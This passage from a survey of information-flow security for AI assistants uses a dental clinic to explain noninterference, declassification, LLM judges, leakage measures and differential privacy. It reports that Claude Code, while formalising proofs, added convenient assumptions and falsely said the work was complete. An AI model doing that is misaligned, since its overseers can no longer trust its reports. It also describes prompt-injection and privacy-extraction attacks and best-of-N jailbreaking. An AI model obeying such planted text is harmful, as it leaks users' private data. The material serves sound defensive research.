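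Most of the lost tasks failed because the plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. So the figures mainly measure how many tasks are lost by resisting manipulation, and are weaker evidence of how many are lost by keeping secrets. Some of the loss also comes from the tasks themselves. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, which is based on Zhou and colleagues' approach, completed 15 of 21 chat tasks without policies and 8 with them. Its designers found that many tasks required flows that no secure policy would allow.

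#### Finding a way out after a block

APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets labels tighten but helps the agent continue after a block. It looks for permitted steps that would make the blocked action acceptable, such as getting an approval the policy requires, and reports them to the agent.

APPA's most distinctive tool is a temporary copy of the conversation. Suppose the assistant needs to find out from a letter from Ana's doctor whether she should stop her blood thinner before the extraction. The program copies the conversation, and the copy reads the letter. The copy may return only a predefined type of answer, here "yes" or "no", and the program then discards the copy. An instruction planted in the letter could make the answer wrong but could not add instructions to the main conversation.

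The short answer is still based on the letter, so the clinic has to decide whether to treat the answer as trusted and who may read it. APPA can also ask a person or an approved program to allow one exact tool call. The approval does not loosen the conversation's label or cover any later call, but it lets the data out, so Kravchenko and colleagues do not claim that APPA provides noninterference.

The researchers tested APPA with three models on 24 standard security tasks and on 20 office workflows that they wrote themselves. Across 1,320 runs, no attack succeeded, and APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of tasks. The runs repeat the same 44 designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be.

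A comparison within the experiment gives better evidence for the value of recovery. On the office workflows, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without temporary copies, and 35.0% without suggestions for getting past a block. The recovery tools therefore made the system more useful, and no attack succeeded in any of the three versions. Two versions of FIDES did much worse on the same workflows, but Kravchenko and colleagues had configured them with policies that lacked several rules the workflows tested.

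### Ben's question about free appointments

When Ben asks about Tuesday morning, the assistant leaves ten o'clock off the list because Ana has booked it. If Ana's booking is deleted from the sequence of commands, Ben gets a different answer, so Ana interferes with him under the 1982 definition. She also interferes with him under the probabilistic version, because the chance that Ben sees ten o'clock on the list is zero if she has booked it and close to one if she hasn't.

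A system that tracks labels would block the reply too. The calendar is labeled for the clinic only, the list of free times inherits that label, and Ben is not a permitted reader. A better model or a more precise tracker would not help, because Ben's answer does depend on Ana's booking.

The clinic could satisfy strict noninterference by reserving certain times for each patient and never offering them to anyone else, but most of those times would go unused. Or the assistant could tell everyone to phone, regardless of what is on the calendar, but then the receptionist would reveal the same information. If the clinic wants the assistant to answer Ben, it needs a weaker rule, such as the one from Pandey and colleagues, under which his reply may depend on the other patients' records only through the list of free times.

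## Permitted disclosures

Ben needs an exception called a declassification, a deliberate and specified release of information that a rule would otherwise keep secret. The clinic wants to reveal which appointment times are free and nothing else about Ana. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a company that publishes the average of its secret salaries. In each case, somebody could use the permitted release to extract more than its designers intended.

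### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify proposed disclosure rules by whether they govern what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when. A rule that governs one of these can leave the others open. In their example, a shop may reveal four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. If the rule doesn't restrict who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and have all sixteen after four purchases.

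For Ben's question, the clinic could answer all four:

| Question | The clinic's answer | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What | Whether each time in the next four weeks is free | The assistant offers only nine o'clock when Ana has an extraction at ten |
| Who | The clinic alone sets the rule | A planted instruction adds patients' names to the list |
| Where | One short program turns the calendar into a list, and the model sees only the list | The model reads the whole calendar and releases facts in ways nobody reviewed |
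| When | The list changes once a day | Ben asks every hour and sees which time becomes free just after Ana cancels |

The clinic can use the rule from Pandey and colleagues to specify what its system may reveal to Ben. Under this rule, if two versions of the other patients' records leave the same times free, Ben must see the same replies with the same probabilities.

Under a definition of this kind, permission to release some data extends to anything that data determines, however hard it is to work out. Suppose the clinic also lets Ben see a booking code for each busy time, computed from the patient's insurance number by a formula that never gives two numbers the same code. Each code then determines the number, so the definition would let the assistant send Ben the number itself. Sabelfeld and Sands make the same point about releasing a scrambled password. The clinic should therefore generate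 its booking codes at random.

Where in the system a disclosure is produced matters even when its content is right. If a model reads the whole calendar and lists exactly the free times, it satisfies the "what" rule, but the clinic has to rely on it to do so every time. If a short program makes the list instead, a reviewer can read the program to check what it discloses.

A rule about when a system may disclose information can depend on an event, such as letting the insurer learn about a treatment only after the dentist has done it. It can also limit how quickly a secret gets out. Without such a limit, a rule that lets Ben test guesses at Ana's date of birth one at a time will eventually give him the whole date.

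### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Robust declassification precisely defines who may influence a disclosure. It requires that if someone who only watches the system cannot distinguish two versions of a secret, then someone who actively interferes with it cannot either. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) explains that, as a result, if one attack fails to reveal a secret, no other attack will. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) adds that an attacker cannot influence whether the system discloses something or what it discloses.

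Suppose the owner of a web page learns nothing about Ana by watching which pages the assistant requests. If the owner then plants an instruction in the page and learns which medicines she takes, the system breaks the rule, because the instruction changed what the system released.

Read strictly, the rule also forbids the assistant to answer Ben, because he learns about Tuesday only if he asks about Tuesday. The clinic could avoid this by publishing the whole four-week list to everyone. It could also use a weaker version of the rule, called qualified robustness, which lets an outsider affect a release through values that the program has explicitly accepted, and these could include Ben's choice of a day.

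Robust declassification does not limit what the clinic itself releases. An assistant that posted Ana's record on the clinic's website every morning would satisfy it, as long as no outsider could affect the posting. The clinic therefore also needs a rule about what may be released. Costa and colleagues note that in FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking system, enforcing the trust rule without the readers rule gives a form of robust declassification. Data could then go to people not on its list of readers, but only when no untrusted text had influenced the call, so the release was presumably intended.

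#### Using a secret without reading it

Ben could also ask the assistant, "Book me the appointment straight after Ana's." He never sees her record, but when the assistant confirms his own appointment at eleven, he learns that hers is at ten.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, analyse the same trick in a sealed-bid auction, where Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can set his own to "Alice's bid plus one". They call this mauling. Earlier definitions that ruled it out relied on markers in the code for each release of a secret and each acceptance of untrusted data, so the verdict depended partly on how the programmer had written the program. Kanniwadi and Myers compare attackers instead, much as cryptographers compare a real service with an ideal one. A program *p* is secure if, for every attacker *A* who can maul, there is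 an attacker *A′* who cannot, such that

⟦*p* | *A*⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A′*⟧

The two sides describe how the program behaves with each attacker, including what the attacker learns, and ≈ means they match. The booking assistant fails this test because someone who had to name a time himself could not reliably book the slot next to Ana's. It would pass if it accepted only times and dates from Ben and never a reference to another patient's record. Kanniwadi and Myers checked their results with Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

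An attacker can also influence a release by making a program stop responding. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) describes a phone app that shows nearby attractions and should reveal only the user's region to its server. The app developer's code could run forever when the user is at a particular address, and the silence would reveal that address to the server. A poor signal can also cause a delay that reveals something about the location, but nobody controls that delay. Cecchetti's definition lets a designer accept the accidental leak and still forbid the deliberate one. The clinic would need this distinction if its assistant ran programs that a model had written after reading a stranger's web page.

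### What Ben may rule out

Another way to define a permitted disclosure is to follow what the observer knows. Before a reply, many versions of the clinic's records are possible as far as Ben can tell. Each reply may let him rule some out, so a smaller set of possibilities means that he knows more. Naumann (2026), in *Assuming You Knew*, gives a definition that, in simplified notation, requires for every step of a run

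*K*(after) ⊇ *K*(before) ∩ *P*

*K*(before) is the set of possibilities that remain for Ben before the reply, given that some reply will arrive, and *K*(after) is the set that remains once he has read it. *P* is the set of possibilities that agree with the truth on everything the policy releases. Ben may rule out any possibility outside *P* but none inside it.

Suppose Ana has an extraction at ten, and Ben already knows that nine and eleven are free. Under the policy, the system may reveal only whether ten o'clock is free.

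| What might be true of ten o'clock | In *P*? | Still possible if the assistant lists every free time | Still possible if it avoids the time after an extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | No |
| An extraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cleaning | Yes | Yes | No |

The first assistant offers nine and eleven, and Ben learns only that ten is busy. The second offers only nine, which lets Ben rule out a cleaning. Because a cleaning is in *P*, the second assistant breaks the rule.

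The definition covers only whether something is possible, not how likely it is. Naumann's programs always give the same output for the same inputs, so a language model's random choices would have to count as a hidden input. The earlier assistant, which varied only how often it used each wording about opening hours, would then count as leaking nothing, because both replies are possible whatever Ana's record contains. Naumann makes the related point that a rule allowing ten password guesses may be reasonable, but not if there are very few possible passwords.

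### A published definition that was wrong

Naumann's paper repairs an earlier one, *Assuming You Know*, which he and Andrey Chudnov published in 2018. In their approach, programmers write notes in a program's code that state what an observer may learn at that point. Their main theorem was that any program passing a step-by-step check, called safety, satisfies the knowledge-based definition. But the proof was flawed, and so was the definition of the release policy, which determined what the notes permitted from the events a run produced. The corrected definition uses the run itself, meaning the sequence of states the program passes through. Chudnov and Naumann announced a correction when they presented the paper, but nobody had checked it by machine.

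In 2026 Naumann gave the corrected text to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had it translate the definitions into Rocq and complete the proofs. The work took about three weeks at an average of an hour a day and produced more than 10,000 lines. Rocq has checked the main theorem and all the other stated results.

The work also exposed errors in the correction. A definition about runs that never finish excluded a case that Naumann's own proof sketches used. Claude Code found a counterexample to a supporting claim that an observer who sees one more event never knows less. Discussion of the counterexample led Naumann to change the definition of knowledge.

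The agent made mistakes that would have weakened the result. One repair it proposed for the counterexample was to limit the claim to programs that were already secure. It tended to add assumptions to its lemmas, which made them easier to prove. It once reported that the substantive work was complete when the proofs still rested on unproved facts, and Naumann had to tell it that he wanted everything checked. He thinks the agent probably saved him time.

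Naumann found the last important flaw when reviewers asked him to explain one part of the safety check better, and he realised that it rejected many harmless programs. The theorem was true with the stricter check, so neither Rocq nor the agent had caught this. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but someone has to judge whether the definitions are right. Garby and colleagues likewise had to replace their first definition of noninterference for runs that might not finish. Before relying on any theorem, the clinic should test its definitions on at least one system that should pass and one that should fail, such as the two assistants in the table above.

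### Releases by fixed rule

The simplest way to decide whether an AI agent may release something is a fixed rule in ordinary code. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting a model suggest a value, such as a time interval, but treating that value as untrusted until a trusted program has put it into a standard form and checked it against trusted data. The program then issues a release for one particular destination. It rejects free-form explanations and can also reject a correctly formatted value that the policy does not allow.

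This kind of check is too weak for Ben's question if the model has seen Ana's treatment. "Nine" and "nine and eleven" are both correctly formatted and agree with the calendar, so a program that only checks the model's suggestion would accept either. The model could then reveal the treatment by choosing between them, so the program has to make the list itself.

Fixed rules can also limit how information is used after its release. In *Agent libOS* (2026), each approval covers one exact message from one sender to one destination, and the agent can use it only once, but the system does not control what the recipient does next. *MNC* (2026) attaches restrictions on forwarding, storage, logging and lifetime to the released information. At the clinic, such restrictions could stop the agent that files a claim from copying Ana's treatment into its long-term memory.

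The main drawback is that somebody has to write all the rules. Girrens and Wang point out that when each tool has its own detailed policy, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. Writing a policy is manageable for a list of free times, but a letter to the insurer explaining why Ana needed an extraction can take too many forms for a policy to cover.

### Releases of a few possible answers

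FIDES offers a way to release something from free text. A separate model with no tools reads the text, and the software restricts its output to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a short list. Costa and colleagues add this type to the label. The types have an order based on how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ short list ⊑ any text

A policy can then make an exception for small answers. In the earlier example, Ana wants a check-up only if the insurer will pay. The clinic's policy could let the assistant act on a "yes" or "no" even though the insurer's reply is untrusted. As with APPA's temporary copies, an instruction planted in the reply could make that answer wrong but could not add anything to it.

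The size of an answer is a poor guide to its sensitivity. A one-word answer to "Does Ana take a blood thinner?" reveals the secret. The label also does not record how many answers the system has released. Combining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, so twenty answers carry the same label as one, even though together they can reveal far more. The clinic would have to list the questions it allows and limit how often the assistant may ask them.

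Costa and colleagues omitted the restriction on output types from the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so their results do not measure how well this kind of release works.

### A second model as judge

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, let a language model decide whether a message may go out. They begin by attacking assistants that protect privacy by following instructions. One such assistant had instructions to verify who was asking, and to get consent from the person concerned, whenever somebody requested information. The attackers avoided making anything that looked like a request:

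- They shared a document with a blank section and invited the assistant to fill in its part.
- They listed true and false facts about a person and asked the assistant to delete the false ones, so the entries it left were the true ones.
- They asked by email for a one-word reply, "completed", while a shared page told the assistant to write the details there.

The assistant leaked 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items respectively, compared with at most 3% under two older attacks. At the clinic, Ben could use the second trick by sending a list of treatments and asking the assistant to remove the ones Ana isn't having.

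Their defence, FlowSeal, puts the check in code outside the assistant:

1. The system records who owns each sensitive record and who may receive it.
2. Code intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to recipients whom the owner trusts and blocks calls to recipients on a blacklist.
3. For anyone else, the code finds the records that the recipient may not see and sends them, with the proposed message, to a separate model.
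4. That model answers SAFE if the message contains nothing derived from the records, and BLOCKED otherwise. It does not see the conversation.
5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the assistant can rewrite the message or ask the owner for consent.

Under the three new attacks, leakage fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the most useful of the other defences and 44.7% for the one described above. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion trick leaked 34.7% of items under another defence and none under FlowSeal. But FlowSeal also withheld more records that it should have shared. When the owner was willing to consent, it delivered 32.7% of the records, while four other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%.

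Shim and colleagues also switched off parts of the system and repeated the shared-document attack:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Second model always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Second model always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

Most of the protection therefore comes from the second model's judgement. The 1.3% in the second row is odd, because a system that blocks every message to an unapproved recipient should leak nothing. Shim and colleagues do not explain it. The model that scored the leaks may have made mistakes, or some information may have escaped by a route the interceptor does not cover.

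### What is left of the theorem

FlowSeal allows a message *c* to go to a destination *d* only if

label(*c*) ⊑ label(*d*), or declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an outside destination "unless declassify(*c*, *d*) erroneously returns SAFE". In their conclusion, they omit this exception and describe a formal guarantee that sensitive records cannot reach unauthorised destinations.

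The theorem is still useful with the exception, because it shows that an attacker cannot avoid the check by disguising a request, the method the three attacks used to defeat the earlier defence. A tester can therefore concentrate on one component with two inputs and two possible answers. But the theorem does not limit how often that component is wrong, so a second model that always answered SAFE would satisfy it.

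Measured error rates cannot fully close this gap. The tests covered known attacks, and Shim and colleagues acknowledge that the second model can miss paraphrases and might miss a fact that an attacker splits across several messages. The assistant may also retry after a block, so, as with prompt injection, a rare error can become likely over many attempts. Withholding the conversation from the second model helps, but the attacker can still influence the wording of the message it checks.

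Some leaks also cannot be detected from a single message. If the assistant offers Ben only nine o'clock because Ana is having an extraction, the second model will probably answer SAFE. Like any monitor that examines one run at a time, it has no other run for comparison. Under the theorem that answer is an error, because the choice of time came from Ana's record.

The correct reply to Ben's original question, "nine and eleven", is derived from Ana's booking, so if the clinic registers bookings as protected records, a second model that followed its instructions exactly would block that reply. FlowSeal tests whether a message is unrelated to a secret, which helps when labels have spread to harmless text. The test does not express a decision to release part of a secret and withhold the rest, so the clinic still needs the program that makes the list of free times.

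*Agent libOS* uses models more safely by letting them block a release or refer it to someone else, but never allow one. A model's mistake then cannot release anything that the fixed rules forbid. The clinic could combine the methods by using a fixed rule to release free times and the treatment codes for claims, a model to stop messages that look wrong, and a member of staff to approve any letter to the insurer that no fixed rule covers.

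## How much is revealed

A disclosure rule classifies releases as allowed or forbidden, but it does not measure how close an allowed release brings someone to a secret, or how much leaks when a check occasionally fails. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, have ways to measure the size of a leak.

### Leakage in bits

Suppose Ben knows that Ana's diagnosis is one of eight, and he considers all eight equally likely. If he guesses, he has a 1/8 chance of being right. The assistant then lets slip how long her appointment will take. The clinic has four appointment lengths, and each one fits two of the eight diagnoses, so Ben's chance rises to 1/2. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) starts from an attacker's best chance of guessing the secret in one try. Leakage is the growth in that chance, in bits:

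leakage = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before) = log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/8) = 2 bits

Each bit of leakage doubles Ben's chance of guessing the secret. A reply that can take only *k* forms can multiply that chance by at most *k*, so a yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit. Noninterference means that the leakage is zero whatever Ben believed beforehand.

The number of bits revealed depends on what the observer is trying to guess. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) uses gain functions, which set how much each guess is worth to the observer for each possible value of the secret. They can reward a guess that is partly or nearly right, allow several tries, or penalise wrong guesses.

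Suppose two of the eight diagnoses need surgery, and both take the longest appointment. Ana's employer wants to know only whether she needs surgery. Without any information, the employer would guess "no" and have a 6/8 chance of being right. The appointment length reveals the answer, yet the leakage is only log₂(1 ÷ 0.75), or about 0.4 bits. A low figure can therefore mean that the guess was already likely to be right. The clinic has to decide which guess it wants to prevent before it sets a limit in bits.

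### What an average hides

An older measure, Shannon entropy, gives the average uncertainty about a secret. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) discusses two programs that show the measure's weakness, each handling a random 64-bit secret.

| Program | Leakage by Shannon entropy | Chance of guessing the whole secret afterwards | Leakage by best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
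| Reveals the whole secret one time in eight | About 8.2 bits | Slightly over 1/8 | About 61 bits |
| Always reveals the last nine bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |

Shannon entropy ranks the first program as slightly safer, even though that program often reveals the whole secret. For this reason, the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring how likely an attacker's best guess is to be right.

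That measure is still an average over the possible replies. Suppose the assistant normally reveals nothing about Ana's diagnosis but states it in one conversation in 1,000. Ben's overall chance of guessing it rises from 12.5% to 12.59%, a leak of 0.01 bits. Yet in 10,000 such conversations, about ten would reveal the full diagnosis, each leaking all three bits. The clinic should therefore limit the leak from the worst single reply as well as the average.

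### Small leaks over many questions

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) studies how leaks combine when several systems draw on the same secret. If each reply can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most a certain factor, all the replies together can multiply it by at most the product of those factors, so the limits add when measured in bits.

The assistant answered "Our doors open at 8 am" 40% of the time if Ana takes a blood thinner and 30% of the time if she does not. If Ben initially thinks the two cases are equally likely, one reply raises his chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 55%, a leak of 0.14 bits. After 100 replies, his chance is about 85%. Adding the 0.14-bit limit for each reply gives 14 bits, but a yes-or-no secret contains at most one bit, so the sum is only an upper bound on the leak.

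The clinic can still use the ceiling to plan. To keep the total below half a bit, it could allow Ben three such replies. It would have to count questions from every account he uses and from anyone who shares answers with him.

### Measuring one passage's influence on a reply

Such sums require the probability of every reply under every possible secret, and nobody can list all these probabilities for a language model with a long prompt. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates an easier quantity called Geometric Information Flow, which is how strongly one passage of the prompt influences one piece of the output.

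The researchers work out what would happen if they added small random noise to the numbers that represent the passage inside the model and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the probabilities of the next token barely move, the passage has little influence on it. The score is

GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the variance of the noise, and λᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to noise in the *i*-th direction. In one example, a hiring assistant is supposed to recommend only people with five years of relevant experience. An applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant obeys. The planted text scores 82 bits, the employer's criteria 27 and the remaining text 16.

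A score like this could ease the main problem with labels, which is that they spread from everything a model reads to everything it writes. Software could act only on the passages that had a large influence on the output.

Štorek and colleagues prove in Lean that, for one output token, the score is at least as large as the true flow from the noise, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. They assume that the model responds smoothly to small changes in the prompt. Noninterference compares records with different words, and replacing "extraction" with "cleaning" is not a small change in this sense. The theorem therefore does not limit what Ben could learn about Ana's treatment.

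The same caution applies to a score of zero. In another example, an assistant turns private notes into a public comment that names a neighbour but leaves out a home address. The address scores zero, while a method based on the model's attention assigns it 9% of the influence. The zero means that slight changes to the address have no direct effect on the comment, though a completely different address might still change it.

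Exact scores take a lot of computation, so the system estimates them and uses mainly their ranking. One test measured how well the highest-ranked tokens separated runs that broke a security rule from runs that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the top 50 tokens averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt-injection benchmarks, but only 0.75 on a benchmark for leaks of private information. The test used the benchmarks' markings of planted and private text, which a live monitor would not have.

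In a more practical version, a second model judges each action after seeing only the few most influential passages. Given three passages, a small model matched the much larger GPT-5.5 on the prompt-injection benchmarks at less than one-eightieth of the cost.

Computing the scores requires access to a model's internals, which the provider would probably not give the clinic. Štorek and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion weights could be used in place of one 200 times larger, changing no detection measure by more than 0.9 percentage points. But any theorem would then apply to the small model and not to the one that wrote the reply.

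### Differential privacy

Instead of measuring leakage afterwards, an operator can limit it in advance with differential privacy, which Xiao and colleagues use for their counts of WhatsApp messages. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the usual definition. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set *E* of possible outputs,

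Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Adding or removing one record barely changes the chance of any result. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit set by ε.

Suppose the clinic publishes how many of its patients take blood thinners. The true number is 120, and the clinic adds random noise that averages 1/ε in size. With ε = 0.5, it might publish 118 or 123. Even someone who knows which of the other patients take blood thinners cannot be sure from this number whether Ana does.

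The promise limits how well Ben can guess. If he thinks it equally likely that Ana does or doesn't take a blood thinner, and δ is zero, the published number can raise his chance of guessing right from 50% to at most 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the limit is 99.3%, which gives Ana almost no protection.

Differential privacy does not stop Ben from learning general facts and applying them to Ana. If the clinic's figures show that most patients over 80 take blood thinners and Ana is 84, he can guess that she takes them too. He could make the same guess if the clinic had left her out of the figures.

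Two rules make the method practical. First, the ε values of successive releases add up, and a service's query budget limits their sum. Second, nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing a released result further, unless they use the original data again.

#### Whose record, and who adds the noise

The definition protects one record, so the operator has to decide what a record is. Xiao and colleagues explain that many systems for text protect a single word or sentence, which can leave much of the message exposed, so they protect the whole message. But one person may send many messages. If Ana has had ten conversations with the assistant and the clinic protects each with ε = 0.5, the guarantee for all ten together weakens to ε = 5. To protect all ten together at ε = 0.5, the clinic would need ten times as much noise.

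The operator also has to decide who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted party holds the exact data and adds noise to the results. In the local model, each person adds noise to their own data before anyone collects it, so they don't have to trust anyone with the exact data, but the results are less accurate.

#### Why it does not fit an individual reply

Noise works well for a count over thousands of people because each person contributes so little. A reply to Ana has to depend on her record. Suppose the assistant must warn patients on blood thinners about bleeding, and the clinic demands ε = 1 for each patient's record. Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026), in *PrivCert*, restate a standard result that applies here. When two datasets differ in *k* records, the two error rates of any test based on the output must add up to at least

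2 ÷ (exp(*k*ε) + 1)

With one record and ε = 1, this is 0.54. The two errors here are failing to warn a patient who takes the drug and warning one who does not. If the assistant made both equally often, it would be wrong for about 27% of patients in each group. The clinic could reduce the errors by raising ε, but that would weaken the protection.

The list of free appointments has the same problem, since noise would sometimes offer Ben a time that Ana has already booked.

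Differential privacy also works poorly for a secret that recurs in many records. If five members of a family share an insurance number, removing one person's record leaves four copies, so the standard guarantee for one record does little to protect the number.

### Summaries of how people use AI

Companies that run chat services want to know what people use them for, and this is the kind of question for which noise is suitable. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them. It works in four main stages:

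1. A model describes each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and drops small groups.
3. A larger model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from one to five.

Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, because it depends on how well the models follow these instructions. Its designers acknowledged that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted in their own copy of the system. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, reported in August 2026 that outside testers could not reidentify any users.

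#### Urania

Liu and colleagues built Urania at Google so that the guarantee would not depend on a model's good behaviour:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A differentially private algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
3. The system adds noise to each group's size and skips the small groups.
4. For a sample of each group's conversations, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords.
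5. A model writes a summary from those keywords alone.

The last model never receives a conversation, so its output cannot reveal more than the keywords do. The total ε is the sum of the amounts used for the centres, the sizes and the keyword counts. This assumes the keyword list is either public or made with its own share of the budget.

Stronger protection quickly removes detail. The researchers compared Urania's topics with those of a similar system without noise.

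| ε for group centres plus keyword counts | Overlap in topics |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.723 |
| 12 | 0.461 |
| 6 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 in the first row to 300 in the last. A model that compared the summaries still preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. This preference is weak evidence of quality, because in one example the private system filed a chat about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

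Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. Their attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected system, where random guessing would score 0.5. The test used ε = 21, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than a billion. The low score against Urania therefore reflects the simplicity of the attack more than the strength of the guarantee. Urania also protects only a single conversation, not everything a user has written.

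Google has since applied the method to requests to Nano Banana, its image generator, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), because the analysts could not look at individual images or conversations. A newer design, *CALLIOPE* (2026), drops the numerical lists and builds its topics from keywords that many conversations share. It also uses one document as the unit of protection.

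#### PrivCert

A private summary can protect everyone and still be false. Takahashi and Hiraoka address this by checking each statement against the data before releasing it:

1. The system proposes statements from public templates, such as "Patients often ask about the cost of whitening", without looking at the conversations.
2. A fixed model judges which conversations support each statement.
3. The system adds noise to the share that do, then subtracts a safety margin.
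4. It releases the statement only if the result is still above a threshold, such as 5% of conversations.

If a statement's true support is below the threshold, the chance of releasing it is at most β, which the researchers set at 5%. The guarantee depends on the fixed model's judgement of what counts as support. It applies to each statement separately, so a report with many statements may still contain a false one.

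At ε = 10 on a public set of chatbot conversations, 1.4% of the released statements lacked enough support, compared with 62% to 73% for two other methods of writing private text. Takahashi and Hiraoka caution against treating this as a ranking of quality, since the methods produce different kinds of output.

A report can contain more errors than the guarantee's 5% might suggest. With ε = 1, the system released only about 2% of the unsupported candidates, which is within the guarantee. But it also released few supported ones, so about 30% of the released statements lacked support. Readers of such a report need to know the 30% figure.

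Checking many statements also makes each one harder to release. With a budget of ε = 10 divided equally among 200 candidates, a statement has an even chance of release only if its supporting conversations exceed the largest number that counts as unsupported by at least 47. A small clinic might never have that many conversations on most topics, but a large chat service easily could.

### A model trained on restricted documents

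When an organisation trains a model on its own documents, any user may be able to extract information that only some employees are allowed to read. Differentially private training suits secrets that appear in one or a few documents, but information about a restricted project can appear in hundreds. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2024) proposes another method for this case.

Suppose a chain of dental clinics trains one model on its payroll documents and another on its purchasing documents. To choose the next word, the system measures how strongly each model favours each candidate relative to that model's typical word, and uses the smaller value. After "Dr Osei's salary is", the payroll model might favour the correct figure by a factor of 5,000 and the purchasing model by a factor of 2. The system uses 2, so the correct figure hardly stands out. For an employee who may read payroll documents,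 the chain also trains the purchasing model on those documents, so that both models strongly favour the correct figure.

Segal and colleagues measure exposure, the factor by which the combined model favours a word more strongly than one of the two original models does. They prove that with this method the exposure of any word is at most

√*D*

where *D* measures how much the two models typically disagree across the whole vocabulary. They also show that no other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower limit. The limit is useful only if the two models agree about most words, and it protects a secret only if just one of them has learned it. If Dr Osei's salary also appears in a purchasing document, both models may know it and the method will let it through. An organisation therefore has to keep documents that share secrets in the same half, which may be impossible if every department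 shares some with another.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews and recipes, treating each film or type of dish as a separate access level. The highest exposure they observed was 4.69, compared with about 85,000 for an earlier method based on differential privacy and 13 billion for an ordinary average of the two models. The combined model also predicted permitted recipes almost as well as a single model trained on everything. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 16.9, compared with 15.6 for the single model and 27.9 for separate models for each access level.

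Some information still got through. An attack that tried to tell sensitive phrases from substitutes scored 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on film reviews, where guessing would score 0.5. The experiments used a model with only 117 million weights, and the method requires running two models for every reply. The limit applies to each token separately, so small exposures can multiply over a longer secret.

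The clinic could more simply keep Ana's record out of training and fetch it only after checking who is asking. Segal and colleagues regard that kind of lookup as a complement to their method. Their method is more useful when an organisation wants a model to learn its vocabulary and style from documents that not everyone may read.

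## What the provider may learn for safety monitoring

Differential privacy suits summaries because it hides individuals, but a provider looking for misuse has to find the one account someone is using to prepare a cyberattack. The clinic's provider already receives everything Ana writes to the assistant, but the specification must still state how long the provider keeps her text, who may open it and what the provider may learn from checking it.

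### Misuse that no single conversation shows

OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers who build on its models, meaning it keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. This differs from a promise not to train on customers' data, which would still let a provider store every conversation for years, where an employee, an intruder or a court could reach it.

A provider that stores nothing can check each request as it arrives, but such checks can miss a threat spread across conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either request could come from an ordinary researcher, but together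 they may be preparation for an attack.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Checking one variation on its own reveals only a single odd request.

Software that detects these patterns of misuse has to keep some information between requests, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The clinic and its provider can negotiate who stores that information and who may read the result.

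### Anthropic's 30-day rule

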